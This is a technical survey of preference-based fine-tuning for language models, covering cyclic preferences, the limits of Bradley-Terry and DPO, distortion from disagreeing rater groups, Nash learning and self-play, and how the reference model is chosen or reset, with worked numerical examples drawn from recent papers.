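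A judge can also be free of cycles without having stable preferences. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that picks a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison from it. No single run contains a cycle, but the rankings from different runs are unrelated. In the paper's tests on housing and emergency-room decisions, a Llama model was the most consistent within a run, while a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Consistency within runs and consistency between runs both need checking, because labels pooled from several internally consistent runs can form a cycle, just as the three groups of people did.

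Based on these studies, real cycles seem fairly rare when the responses differ clearly in quality and the judge is competent. Milder failures of Bradley-Terry, such as the 70% example, produce no majority cycle, so counting cycles will miss them.

### A test to run before training

Presentation order is the first thing to check, because it can create cycles that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose three responses are equally good, but showing a response first adds 0.2 to its log-odds of being preferred. If A appears before B, B before C, and C before A, each beats the next 55% of the time. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for this bias in the Bradley-Terry formula. Averaging each pair's log-odds across the two orders cancels the bias.

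A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a random sample of prompts, and sample at least three responses to each from whatever source will supply the training pairs. Don't discard close pairs.
2. Collect repeated labels on every pair, half in each order. Have each rater judge all the pairs for a prompt, mixed with other prompts so that they don't simply remember their answers, and record who gave each label.
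3. Calculate the preference rates for all raters together and, where there are enough labels, for each rater separately. If individual raters fit a single score but the pooled rates don't, the cause is probably disagreement between people.
4. Measure the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Find the rates that best fit the labels while satisfying the condition, simulate many datasets of the same size from them, and see how often the simulated violations are as large as the real ones.
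5. If the condition appears to hold, estimate the triangle-curl, both with and without a correction for flipped labels.
6. Report the size of each departure with a confidence interval, resampling whole prompts to calculate it. Report how the violations are spread across prompts as well, since a few difficult prompts may account for most of them.

The fifth step has no standard method yet. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work. Calculating the log-odds from the labels and squaring the curl gives too high an answer, because squaring makes random errors in either direction positive. In the 70% example, the true squared curl is 0.72, but with ten labels per pair, sampling error adds about 1.4. Unanimous labels also make the estimated log-odds infinite.

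One way to avoid the upward bias is to split the labels for each pair into two random halves, calculate the curl from each half, and multiply the two results. The errors in the halves are independent, so they roughly cancel when averaged over many prompts. Adding half a vote to each side of every pair keeps the log-odds finite but introduces some bias when there are few labels. If every triple looked like the 70% example, 100 prompts with 20 labels per pair would give an estimate of about 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.2. That takes 6,000 judgements, which is affordable with an automatic judge but expensive with people.

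## What DPO learns from cyclic or divided preferences, and what can replace it

When preferences don't fit a single score, DPO still finds the scores with the lowest loss and gives no warning. Those scores then depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal. Equal implicit rewards mean that DPO returns the reference model unchanged.

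Now suppose that nobody compares C with A. Score gaps of 0.85 between A and B and between B and C fit the remaining data perfectly, so DPO predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true rate is 30%.

The table shows the optimum for several mixtures of pairs, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response the same probability.

| C–A pairs, relative to each of the other two | Predicted rate for A over C | Policy: A | Policy: B | Policy: C |
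|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as common | 42% | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| Equally common | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half as common | 60% | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Absent | 84% | 99.98% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

The raters are the same in every row. Leaving out the A–B pairs would make B the favourite, and leaving out the B–C pairs would make C the favourite. The favourite therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, which would not affect the optimum under Bradley-Terry with a realisable reward and full support.

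### How much loss a cycle causes

Wills and colleagues bound the damage in terms of *excess loss*, which is DPO's loss minus the lowest loss of any predictor, including one that stores a separate preference rate for every pair. Let I be the triangle-curl, s a score that the network can express, and s* a response's average log-odds of beating a random opponent. Write Δs for the difference between two responses' scores. The lowest excess loss is then at most

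⅛ · (smallest mean squared difference between Δs and Δs*) + I/24

The first term measures the limits of the network, and the second comes only from the preferences. Even the best scores leave a mean squared error of I/3 in the log-odds. The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds ¼, so each unit of squared error adds at most ⅛ to the loss.

The bound assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, that swapping them reverses the preference, and that the log-odds have a finite mean square. This last condition rules out unanimous preferences.

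We can check the bound on the balanced cycle by drawing each response independently, with A, B and C equally likely. Two draws differ two thirds of the time. When they do, predicting 50% instead of 70% adds 0.082 to the expected loss, so the average excess loss is 0.055. The squared curl is 6.46 when three draws are all different, which happens two ninths of the time, and zero otherwise. I is therefore about 1.44 and the bound is 0.060, only slightly above the true value.

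A lower bound, δ²I/6, also holds if every true rate and every rate the network can predict lies between δ and 1 − δ. For this cycle δ must be below 0.3, so the lower bound is at most 0.022.

A larger model can't remove this error. It still assigns one implicit reward to each response, so the three reward gaps around the cycle add up to zero, while the true log-odds add up to 2.54.

In a milder failure, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all 70% of the time, the curl is a third as large and the bound on the excess loss is a ninth as large, below 0.007.

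### What an average hides when groups disagree

Two groups of users can produce a tie in the data even though one response is worth far more to people overall than the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this by giving each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. Each user chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number k. A larger k makes choices more predictable.

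Suppose the logistic curve relating differences in value to choice probabilities has steepness k = 5. One user in five values response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20 and each alternative's is only 0.08, yet A wins just 50.07% of its comparisons. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong moves a user's choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

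Gölz and colleagues define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.5 at k = 5. Without a KL constraint, DPO's distortion is at most the square of this, or 6.4, and for large k it is at least about k. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially in k.

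The exponential case again depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose k is 10 and one user in a thousand values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The rest value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. B beats C in 0.10% of comparisons, and A beats C in 0.06%, so if nearly all comparisons involve C, B gets a higher fitted reward than A. If the reference model almost never writes C, and the KL constraint keeps C rare in the policy's outputs, the policy can only choose between A and B. It chooses B, whose average utility is 0.001, over A, whose average utility is 0.1. A would beat B in 73% of direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any of these comparisons.

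This example requires pairs from a source very unlike the reference model, which is one more reason to sample pairs from the reference model itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case. Their measure assumes that a utility of 0.1 means the same for one person as for another, and a model with high average utility can still serve a small group badly.

### Does a more detailed representation help?

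A reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and then computes a score from them. If two responses have the same representation, they get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split the excess loss into two parts. Let p be the true preference rate for a pair, and p̃ its average over all the pairs that the representation can't tell apart from this one. Then

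excess loss = E[ KL( p ‖ p̃ ) ] + E[ KL( p̃ ‖ predicted rate ) ]

The first part, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, occurs because no set of scores fits the preference rates that remain.

In the balanced cycle, a representation that can't distinguish A, B and C has an embedding loss of 0.055 and no agreement cost. One that distinguishes all three has no embedding loss but an agreement cost of 0.055, so the total error is the same.

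Dong and colleagues found the same movement in data on jokes and types of sushi, both for explicit reward models and for DPO's implicit reward. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that the richest representation can be suboptimal. But if a richer representation keeps all the old distinctions, a reward model can ignore the new ones, so its lowest achievable loss can't rise. An intermediate minimum must therefore come from imperfect fitting, from restrictions on the reward, or from representations that don't keep the old distinctions. Their theory restricts the reward by limiting how extreme its predictions can be.

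### Why pairs may not reveal who disagrees

DPO could train a separate policy for each group of raters if the groups were known, but anonymous labels often don't contain enough information to identify them. Suppose 70% of labels favour A over B. Every rater might choose A with probability 70%, or 70% of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. With one label per rater, the two populations produce identical data.

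*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each label, no M-estimator (any method that fits a model by minimising an average loss) can consistently estimate how much raters' reward differences vary. Having two labels known to come from the same rater is enough to overcome this limit. For example, if two pairs of responses both split raters 70 to 30 along the same group lines, each rater's two labels will either both match the majority or both oppose it. If raters instead chose independently at random with the same 70–30 odds, this would happen only 58% of the time.

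Rankings also link several judgements by one person. Raheja and Pochhi report a result that pairwise preferences alone are not enough to identify the distribution of rater types, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for adding a third option to each comparison. It also describes a method that alternates between inferring hidden types and training a policy for each. Anyone using such a method still has to decide which policy a new user should get.

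Giving raters a third option, "no preference", helps with another ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice hides. A 70–30 split might come from raters who barely care, and a "no preference" button would be an easy way to show this.

### The near-duplicate objection

*RLHF and IIA* challenges an assumption in the Bradley-Terry model when it is extended to choices among several responses. This assumption, called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two others. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". The two cat answers should share the cat lovers' votes, leaving "dog" with half. But if the model is fitted to pairwise comparisons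 that each split evenly, it gives every answer a probability of one third.

The error can make the fitted reward favour the kind of answer that only a minority prefers. If 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and each question offers two answers of the first kind and one of the second, the votes split 30%, 30% and 40%, so the fitted reward favours the second kind. In an experiment, simulated raters chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs matched their choices in about 70% of test comparisons. When each training question instead offered three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, the match rate fell below 50%.

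For DPO and RLHF, this failure occurs only when questions have at least three options, so ordinary pairwise data avoid it. A team that collects "pick the best" votes can't fix the problem by splitting each vote into winner–loser pairs. In the 60–40 example, the minority's answer would win 57% of the resulting pairs against the majority's kind of answer. Splitting full rankings into all their pairs does preserve the 60–40 preference.

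Near-duplicates can still distort what DPO learns from pairwise data if the preferences don't fit a single score. In the 70% cycle, adding a paraphrase of B doubles the comparisons involving B. This affects the scores in the same way as halving the C–A pairs, which made A the favourite in the table above.

RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model makes the same errors because it fits the same scores to the same comparisons, so these faults are not a reason to prefer it to DPO. *RLHF and IIA* proves the near-duplicate failure for both methods. Avoiding the faults requires changing the preference model, the objective or the questions raters are asked.

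### DPO with ties

The cheapest change keeps DPO and lets raters declare a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tests two older statistical models for this. In the Rao-Kupper version, a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

P(first wins) = σ( m − α )

where m is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. The probability that the second wins is σ(−m − α), and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With α = log 3, equally good responses tie half the time. The Davidson version instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. In both, a pair labelled as a win pushes the margin up, while a tie pulls it towards zero.

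The experiments covered two translation tasks and the Reddit summaries. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance. The two new versions, trained with the same tied pairs, performed about as well as DPO without them and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. They were also better at recognising ties. On held-out Chinese–English translations at β = 0.1, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 72% of tied pairs and 75% of clear ones. Under the same rule, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 33% of tied pairs and 87% of clear ones.

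These ties were selected automatically rather than by people. In the translation tasks they were pairs with nearly equal scores on an automatic quality measure, and in summarisation they were pairs with small margins under an earlier DPO model. The results show that near-equal pairs can help restrain training, but they don't show how well the method handles human verdicts of "no preference".

Adding ties doesn't solve the problem of cyclic preferences. Each response still has one score, so with balanced comparisons the optimum is still the reference model. The change requires only tie labels and a value for the threshold.

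### Preference models that can represent a cycle

To represent a cycle, a model must predict log-odds that are not differences of scores. The most direct way is to train a network that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins. Such a network can fit any set of win rates, but comparing K responses with one another takes on the order of K² runs.

The general preference model reduces this to K runs by giving each response a vector v of 2d numbers. It computes the log-odds as

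vᵀ W v′

where W is a matrix that changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses reverses the preference. With d = 1 and vectors of equal length, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds are a constant times the sine of the angle between two points. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart, with a constant of 0.98, reproduces all three 70% rates exactly.

This geometry cannot represent a response D that beats all three, because D only beats responses less than 180 degrees ahead of it on the circle, and A, B and C do not all fit within any half of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that representing a cycle together with a response that beats all its members requires d above 1, and that for any fixed d there is some cycle for which this is impossible.

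Their solution, the hybrid reward-cyclic model, adds an ordinary score r:

log-odds = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀ W v′

The three responses in the cycle have equal scores, so the vectors alone determine the preferences among them. Giving D a high score then puts it above the other three without changing the cycle. This takes 2d + 1 numbers per response instead of one, but the extra computation is negligible compared with running the network.

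On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers, the gains were small. With Gemma-2B-it as the base, accuracy was 55.9% for Bradley-Terry, 56.4% for the better general preference model and 57.6% for the better hybrid. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%, in the same order. On Llama, removing a component of the larger hybrid sometimes raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so differences of this size may not mean much. The clearest evidence for the hybrid comes from artificial data with a built-in cycle and a favourite, where it learned faster than the general preference model and became more accurate.

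More flexible models also need comparisons that cover more of the pairs. If nobody compares C with A, a circle can fit the other two 70% rates while predicting anything from 16% to 84% for A over C. Bradley-Terry fitted to the same two rates gives a single prediction, 84%, which is wrong.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model that represents cycles doesn't provide a reward to maximise, so training needs a different objective. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

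maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P( π beats π′ )

In Nash learning, two policies each write one response, and a preference model gives the probability that the first response wins. IPO also uses win rates, but it measures them against a fixed set of opponents, while Nash learning uses the strongest opponent available. In practice, a KL penalty or limit keeps both policies near the reference policy.

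The 70% cycle is a noisy game of rock, paper, scissors. Without a KL penalty, the solution gives each response a probability of one third, and no opponent beats this even mix more than half the time. If the reference probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%, DPO on balanced comparisons leaves them unchanged, and an opponent that always answers A would beat the resulting policy 57% of the time.

Nash learning's solution depends on the preference rates, not on how often each pair appears, as long as there are enough labels to estimate every rate. Gölz and colleagues can therefore prove that it attains the lowest distortion any method can guarantee (2.5 at k = 5), whatever the reference model, KL limit or mixture of pairs. In their example with the rarely written response C, Nash learning would choose A based on its 73% win rate over B.

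Nash learning doesn't necessarily protect minority preferences. If 70% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 30% always prefer the longer one, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives the shortest answer.

### Self-play in practice

Self-play methods approach the Nash solution by training a policy against its own earlier versions. One round of self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) works as follows:

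1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to estimate each response's average win rate against the others.
3. Train the policy so that the log of each response's new probability divided by its old one equals η × (win rate − ½), where η is a step size.

The next round starts from the new policy. In the cycle, suppose the policy writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Their win rates are 52%, 44% and 54%, so the next policy writes A and C more often and B less often. Over many exact updates, the policy circles the even mix of A, B and C and slowly drifts away from it.

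The average of the policies from all rounds approaches the even mix if the step size is small enough. The convergence theorem of Huang and colleagues applies to this average, so a team that deploys only the last policy doesn't get the guarantee. Raheja and Pochhi cite a method, EGPO, whose last policy converges. All these methods need a preference model and fresh samples in every round, so they are at least as demanding as on-policy DPO with a learned judge.

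Huang and colleagues also vary the preference model during self-play. In round t, they multiply the score part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t, so that the policy trains first on broad differences in quality and later on the cycles. With λ = 1, the setting in their main experiments, the cyclic part has no weight in round 1, so the policy would learn nothing from a pure cycle in that round. By round 3, the cyclic part has 42% of its full weight.

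With a preference model based on Gemma-2B-it, this schedule reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, after three rounds. SPPO reached 42.1% with the general preference model and 40.9% with Bradley-Terry. In a separate test, the larger Gemma-2-9B-it was trained and scored by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. The starting model scored 38.4%, SPPO with Bradley-Terry 48.8%, and the hybrid with the changing schedule 52.2%.

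About three quarters of that last improvement came from self-play with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which can't represent cycles. The remaining 3.4 points may come from representing cycles, but they could also come from the hybrid's extra parameters or different training schedule. The benchmarks don't measure how cyclic the preferences are, and the main comparisons were with other forms of self-play, not with on-policy DPO. A more informative experiment would train all these methods on comparisons with a known triangle-curl and check whether the hybrid's advantage grows as the curl increases.

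## Choosing the reference model and deciding whether to keep it fixed

Nearly every method discussed so far compares the policy with a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model that training also starts from. This default is sensible, but it uses one model for three purposes, and sometimes no single model suits all three.

### Three jobs for one model

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. The optimal RLHF policy reweights the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), so it keeps the reference's fluency and knowledge along with its flaws. For this purpose, the best reference is the best model the team has.

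The reference also sets the zero point of the implicit reward. A response has an implicit reward of zero if training has not changed its probability. The DPO margin therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a positive margin does not guarantee that the policy now favours the preferred response.

Finally, the original recipe presumes that the reference wrote the compared responses, which helps a finite dataset to cover what the policy writes.

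These jobs conflict when, for example, a team with a small model downloads pairs written by a much stronger one. Using its own model as the reference gives the right anchor and zero point, but the pairs may contain few responses that its policy would write. Using the stronger model as the reference matches the source of the data, but the margins no longer start at zero. Suppose the stronger model gives the preferred response e³⁰ times the probability of the rejected one, while the policy finds them equally likely. At β = 0.1, the margin starts at −3 and the gradient weight at 0.95 instead of 0.5. The margin becomes positive only once the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the stronger model does.

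A compromise is to fine-tune the small model on the preferred responses first, then use the result as both the starting point and the reference, as Rafailov and colleagues did. This brings the reference closer to the data, but the reference also learns any faults in the preferred responses, and the KL penalty then discourages the model from moving away from them.

### When the reference strongly favours the worse response

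Write δ for the log of a policy's probability ratio between the preferred response and the other one, log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x). It is positive if the policy favours the better response. In these terms, the earlier rule for the optimal odds becomes

δ_opt = δ_ref + ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) / β

Yang and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on this equation. In the earlier example of a 75% preference, the reward gap is about 1.1, so at β = 0.1 the log ratio rises by 11. Starting from a reference log ratio of −15, it ends at −4, so the policy still gives the worse response about 55 times the probability of the better one.

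The optimal policy ranks the better response first only if the share of raters who prefer it exceeds σ(−β·δ_ref). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 82% for a reference ratio δ_ref of −15, 95% for −30 and 99.3% for −50. In the example, halving β to 0.05 doubles the shift to 22, which moves the ratio from −15 under the reference to 7 under the optimal policy. However, β applies to every pair, so lowering it also lets the policy drift further from the reference on pairs the reference ranked correctly.

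### Does this separate DPO from RLHF?

Yang and colleagues' main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ_opt is positive for every pair in the dataset.

To test this with the example, suppose the data contain unlimited labels for this pair, 75% favouring one response and 25% the other, and the network can represent any ratio. The expected DPO loss is 0.693 at the starting ratio of −15, falls to its minimum of 0.562 at −4, and rises to 0.576 at 0. RLHF also ends at −4. The same calculation would work if the optimum were at 4.

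The theorem gives a different answer because its proof changes the data halfway through. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, raise δ slightly for one pair, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour y⁺. The loss rises if the 25% that favour y⁻ are included. The step also doesn't rely on the condition failing, so it would apply equally to pairs that satisfy the condition. That would contradict the other half of the theorem, in which the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss when the condition holds.

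In their appendix, they reply that DPO pushes the ratio towards infinity while RLHF stops at −4. This is true with one label per pair, but it is equally true when RLHF stops at 4. An infinite ratio would also put the better response first, so by their own standard the difference would favour DPO.

Their other reply is that if RLHF ends up preferring worse responses, engineers can see that the KL penalty is too strong or the reward model is inaccurate, whereas DPO's loss curve shows nothing wrong. They are right about the loss curve, but DPO has the same β to adjust, and engineers can calculate δ_ref for every pair before training.

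The result therefore describes a limit of the objective that DPO and RLHF share. It is still useful, because many people expect either method to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones, and neither guarantees this.

DPO also learns more slowly from a pair as it corrects it, because the pair's gradient weight falls. If the reference log-ratio is −15 and β is 0.1, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time the two responses are equally likely under the policy. If the log-ratio is −47, the weight has dropped below 0.01 by that point. Training may therefore stop before the policy reverses the reference's order, even where the optimum would reverse it.

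### How often does the order stay wrong?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO seldom reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. This was well below the accuracy they calculated for a model that perfectly optimised the DPO or RLHF objective. The objective that the two methods share therefore explains only part of the failure, and incomplete optimisation explains much of the rest.

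They also show that if the reference favours the worse response by c in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is below −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it must fall below 0.47 if c is 5, 0.20 if c is 15, and 0.007 if c is 50. The average loss can fall a long way just from lower loss on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly.

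Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs fail their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average shift from the reward was only 0.20. That shift implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which would mean that raters choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. This is hard to believe, and the reward scores were probably not on the log-odds scale that the formula needs. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a gap of 1.1 on every pair would lower the failure rate to about 37%, which is still high. At β = 0.01, the same gap would lower it to under 1%.

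The gaps can be even larger on ready-made data. In *P²-DPO*, a study of models that answer questions about images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated a measure called Implicit Preference Strength for RLHF-V, a public dataset in which people corrected false statements in models' descriptions. The measure appears to be the base model's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. The average was −58.5, and 68.3% of pairs had a negative value. At β = 0.1, a pair with the average gap would need 99.7% agreement among raters before the optimal policy favoured the preferred response.

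They compared this with two kinds of pair that the model generated. Pairs contrasting its answers to a sharpened and a partly erased image averaged 12.4, with 8.5% negative. Pairs contrasting its answers to clean and noisy images averaged 45.6, but 44.2% were negative. Part of the difference may reflect who wrote the text, since a model tends to assign higher probability to model-written sentences than to a person's corrections.

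DPO training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every response starts with an implicit reward of zero, however improbable it is, and the gradient weight starts at 0.5. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' argument that DPO can hardly learn from a preferred response that the reference almost never writes. They argue that such a response's implicit reward is already near infinity, so the gradient vanishes.

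Negative log-ratios don't always mean that the reference model is more likely to write bad answers than good ones. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so if a token has a typical probability of 0.6, every extra 100 tokens lower a response's log-probability by about 51. A preferred response can therefore have a log-ratio of −50 just because it is longer. A policy can still write long answers most of the time, because there are vastly more of them, even if each one is less probable than a particular short answer. If the policy would never write either response in a pair, the order in which it ranks them has no direct effect on users. The failure rate is better read as a warning about how far the data are from the model than as the share of bad answers to expect.

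### Requiring the better response to come first

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds γ times the average δ over the dataset to the RLHF objective. After some approximation, the result is DPO with an extra margin to overcome:

−log σ( m − γ · ( 1/π_ref(y⁺|x) + 1/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

The extra term is largest for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, so CPO pushes hardest on the pairs where DPO makes the least progress. As written, though, the term is enormous. Even a 50-token response can have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, so with the γ of 0.25 used in the experiments, the required margin would exceed 10¹⁴. The gradient weight would then stay at 1, and β would have no restraining effect. The experiments presumably used a more moderate scale, such as average probability per token.

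On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 26.6% on length-corrected AlpacaEval and DPO scored 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%. Training also started from the damaged model, so this test can't separate the effect of using it as the reference from the effect of starting from it.

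Another of their tests casts doubt on the explanation. They replaced every negative reference ratio with zero and ran ordinary DPO. In the running example, this moves the optimum from −4 to 11, which removes the supposed cause of failure. The modified DPO scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO with the same judge. CPO's gains may therefore come mostly from something else, such as stronger gradients late in training.

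A stricter version of the method requires δ to exceed a fixed positive number for every pair in the dataset. If two raters label the same pair in opposite ways, no policy can satisfy both requirements. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this version still needs experimental validation.

### Resetting the reference after each round

Many teams train in rounds, usually with new comparisons each time, and use the policy from one round as the reference for the next. If each round fits the same reward exactly, this does not let the policy escape a bad original reference without weakening the penalty.

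Let π₀ be the original reference. The first round gives

π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the normalising constant depends only on the prompt. The second round uses π₁ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( 2r(x, y)/β )

After K rounds, the exponent is K·r(x, y)/β, which equals r(x, y)/(β/K), so the final policy is the one that a single round with the original reference would produce at β/K.

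In the example, the log ratio rises from −15 to −4, then to 7 and 18. Resetting overturns the reference's order in the second round, but a single run at β = 0.05 would also do this. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous policy, not the total distance from π₀.

In practice, the reward fitted in each round also contains errors, which add up in the same way. If round k fits a reward of r + e_k, the final exponent contains the sum of the errors from all K rounds. If the judge always overrates long answers, that bias is added K times. Independent errors partly cancel, so after four rounds the true reward is counted four times, while the typical size of the total random error only doubles. Resetting the reference therefore works better with careless labelling than with a consistent bias, provided that each round has fresh labels.

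TR-DPO (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) updates the reference during a run. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes a soft update as blending the current policy into the reference, and a hard update as replacing the reference with the current policy at intervals. We can approximate soft updates by assuming that the reference's log-probabilities move a fraction α of the way to the policy's after each of K exact rounds. The effective β is then β/(1 + α(K − 1)). With α = 0.5 and three rounds, it is half the nominal value, compared with a third under full resets. Actual updates blend network weights and happen long before the policy reaches its optimum, so the approximation gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

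Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B with 10% of labels flipped at random, updating the reference to the latest policy each round. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the drop to noise that accumulates through the reference. Another possible cause is that three rounds at a β of 0.1 give an effective β of 0.033 relative to the original reference. Testing this would require iterative DPO with a fixed reference, which they did not include in their comparison.

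Their remedy is to build each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. Without an extra term to prevent it, the weights tended to collapse onto one checkpoint, and the final policy beat the supervised fine-tuned model in 63.0% of comparisons. With the term at its best setting, the final policy won 68.4%. Keeping some of the earlier policies in the reference seems to help, which makes sense if full resets remove too much of the original anchor.

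### A second pass with a trained guide

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, change the reference but not the starting point:

1. Train the supervised fine-tuned model with DPO or another preference method.
2. Make the trained model the reference, which they call a guide.
3. Go back to the supervised fine-tuned model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide as the reference.

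The guide changes the gradient weights from the first step. At β = 0.05, if the first pass raised a pair's log ratio by 20, the pair starts the second pass with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5. If the first pass lowered the ratio by 20, the weight is 0.27. The second pass therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model could learn in the first pass, and less to pairs that conflict with the rest of the data. Some of these conflicting pairs may be mislabelled.

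Pan and colleagues tested this on four models and tuned the settings for each method. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores when DPO is used for the first pass.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 |

Pre-DPO takes twice as much training as DPO, so the Pre-DPO paper also reports results for DPO trained for two passes over the data with the usual reference model. These runs scored 11.0 and 35.2 on the two Llama models, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

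A change in the effective β might. If both passes fit the reward exactly, with β₁ in the first and β₂ in the second, the guide equals the original reference times exp(r/β₁), up to normalisation, and the final policy multiplies this by exp(r/β₂). The starting point drops out, and the result equals one pass with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

For the Llama instruct model, the best β was 0.05 in both passes, which is equivalent to one pass at 0.025. The search for ordinary DPO's best β included 0.01 and 0.05 but nothing in between. For the two base models, DPO did best at 0.005, the lowest value tried, and the second pass lowers the effective β a little further. Any benefit beyond that of a lower effective β must come from how the weights affect unfinished training. This is plausible, but running ordinary DPO at the equivalent β would be a useful control.

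Another test split the pairs into two halves. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6, and Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with a guide trained on the same half and 12.9 with a guide trained on the other. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. The benefit seems to vary a good deal with the data.

### Several references

Averaging several references might reduce the harm done by any one of them. The natural objective penalises a weighted sum of the KL divergences from each reference, with weights α_k that add up to 1. A proposal called multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO) treats this objective as hard to solve and uses an approximation, in which the combined reference is

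π̃(y|x) = 1 / Σ α_k / π_k(y|x)

This harmonic average stays close to the lowest probability. If two equally weighted references assign a response probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the average is about 0.002. The probabilities that references assign to a whole response can differ by many orders of magnitude, in which case the reference with the lowest probability effectively determines the average.

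The objective has a simple exact solution. The weighted sum of divergences equals, up to a constant, the divergence from a single reference proportional to the product of the π_k(y|x), each raised to the power α_k. The only change to the DPO loss is that δ_ref becomes the weighted average of the references' ratios. If two equally weighted references have ratios of −15 and 5, the combined ratio is −5 and the optimum in the running example becomes 6.

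In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested whether using several references helps. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters using seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. They tried the original MRPO, a method that averages the DPO losses from the separate references, and several new ways to choose the weights. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, six of the seven references, each used alone in DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, only one combination did better than these single references, and its lead was within the error bars. The original methods failed numerically on UltraFeedback within five batches.

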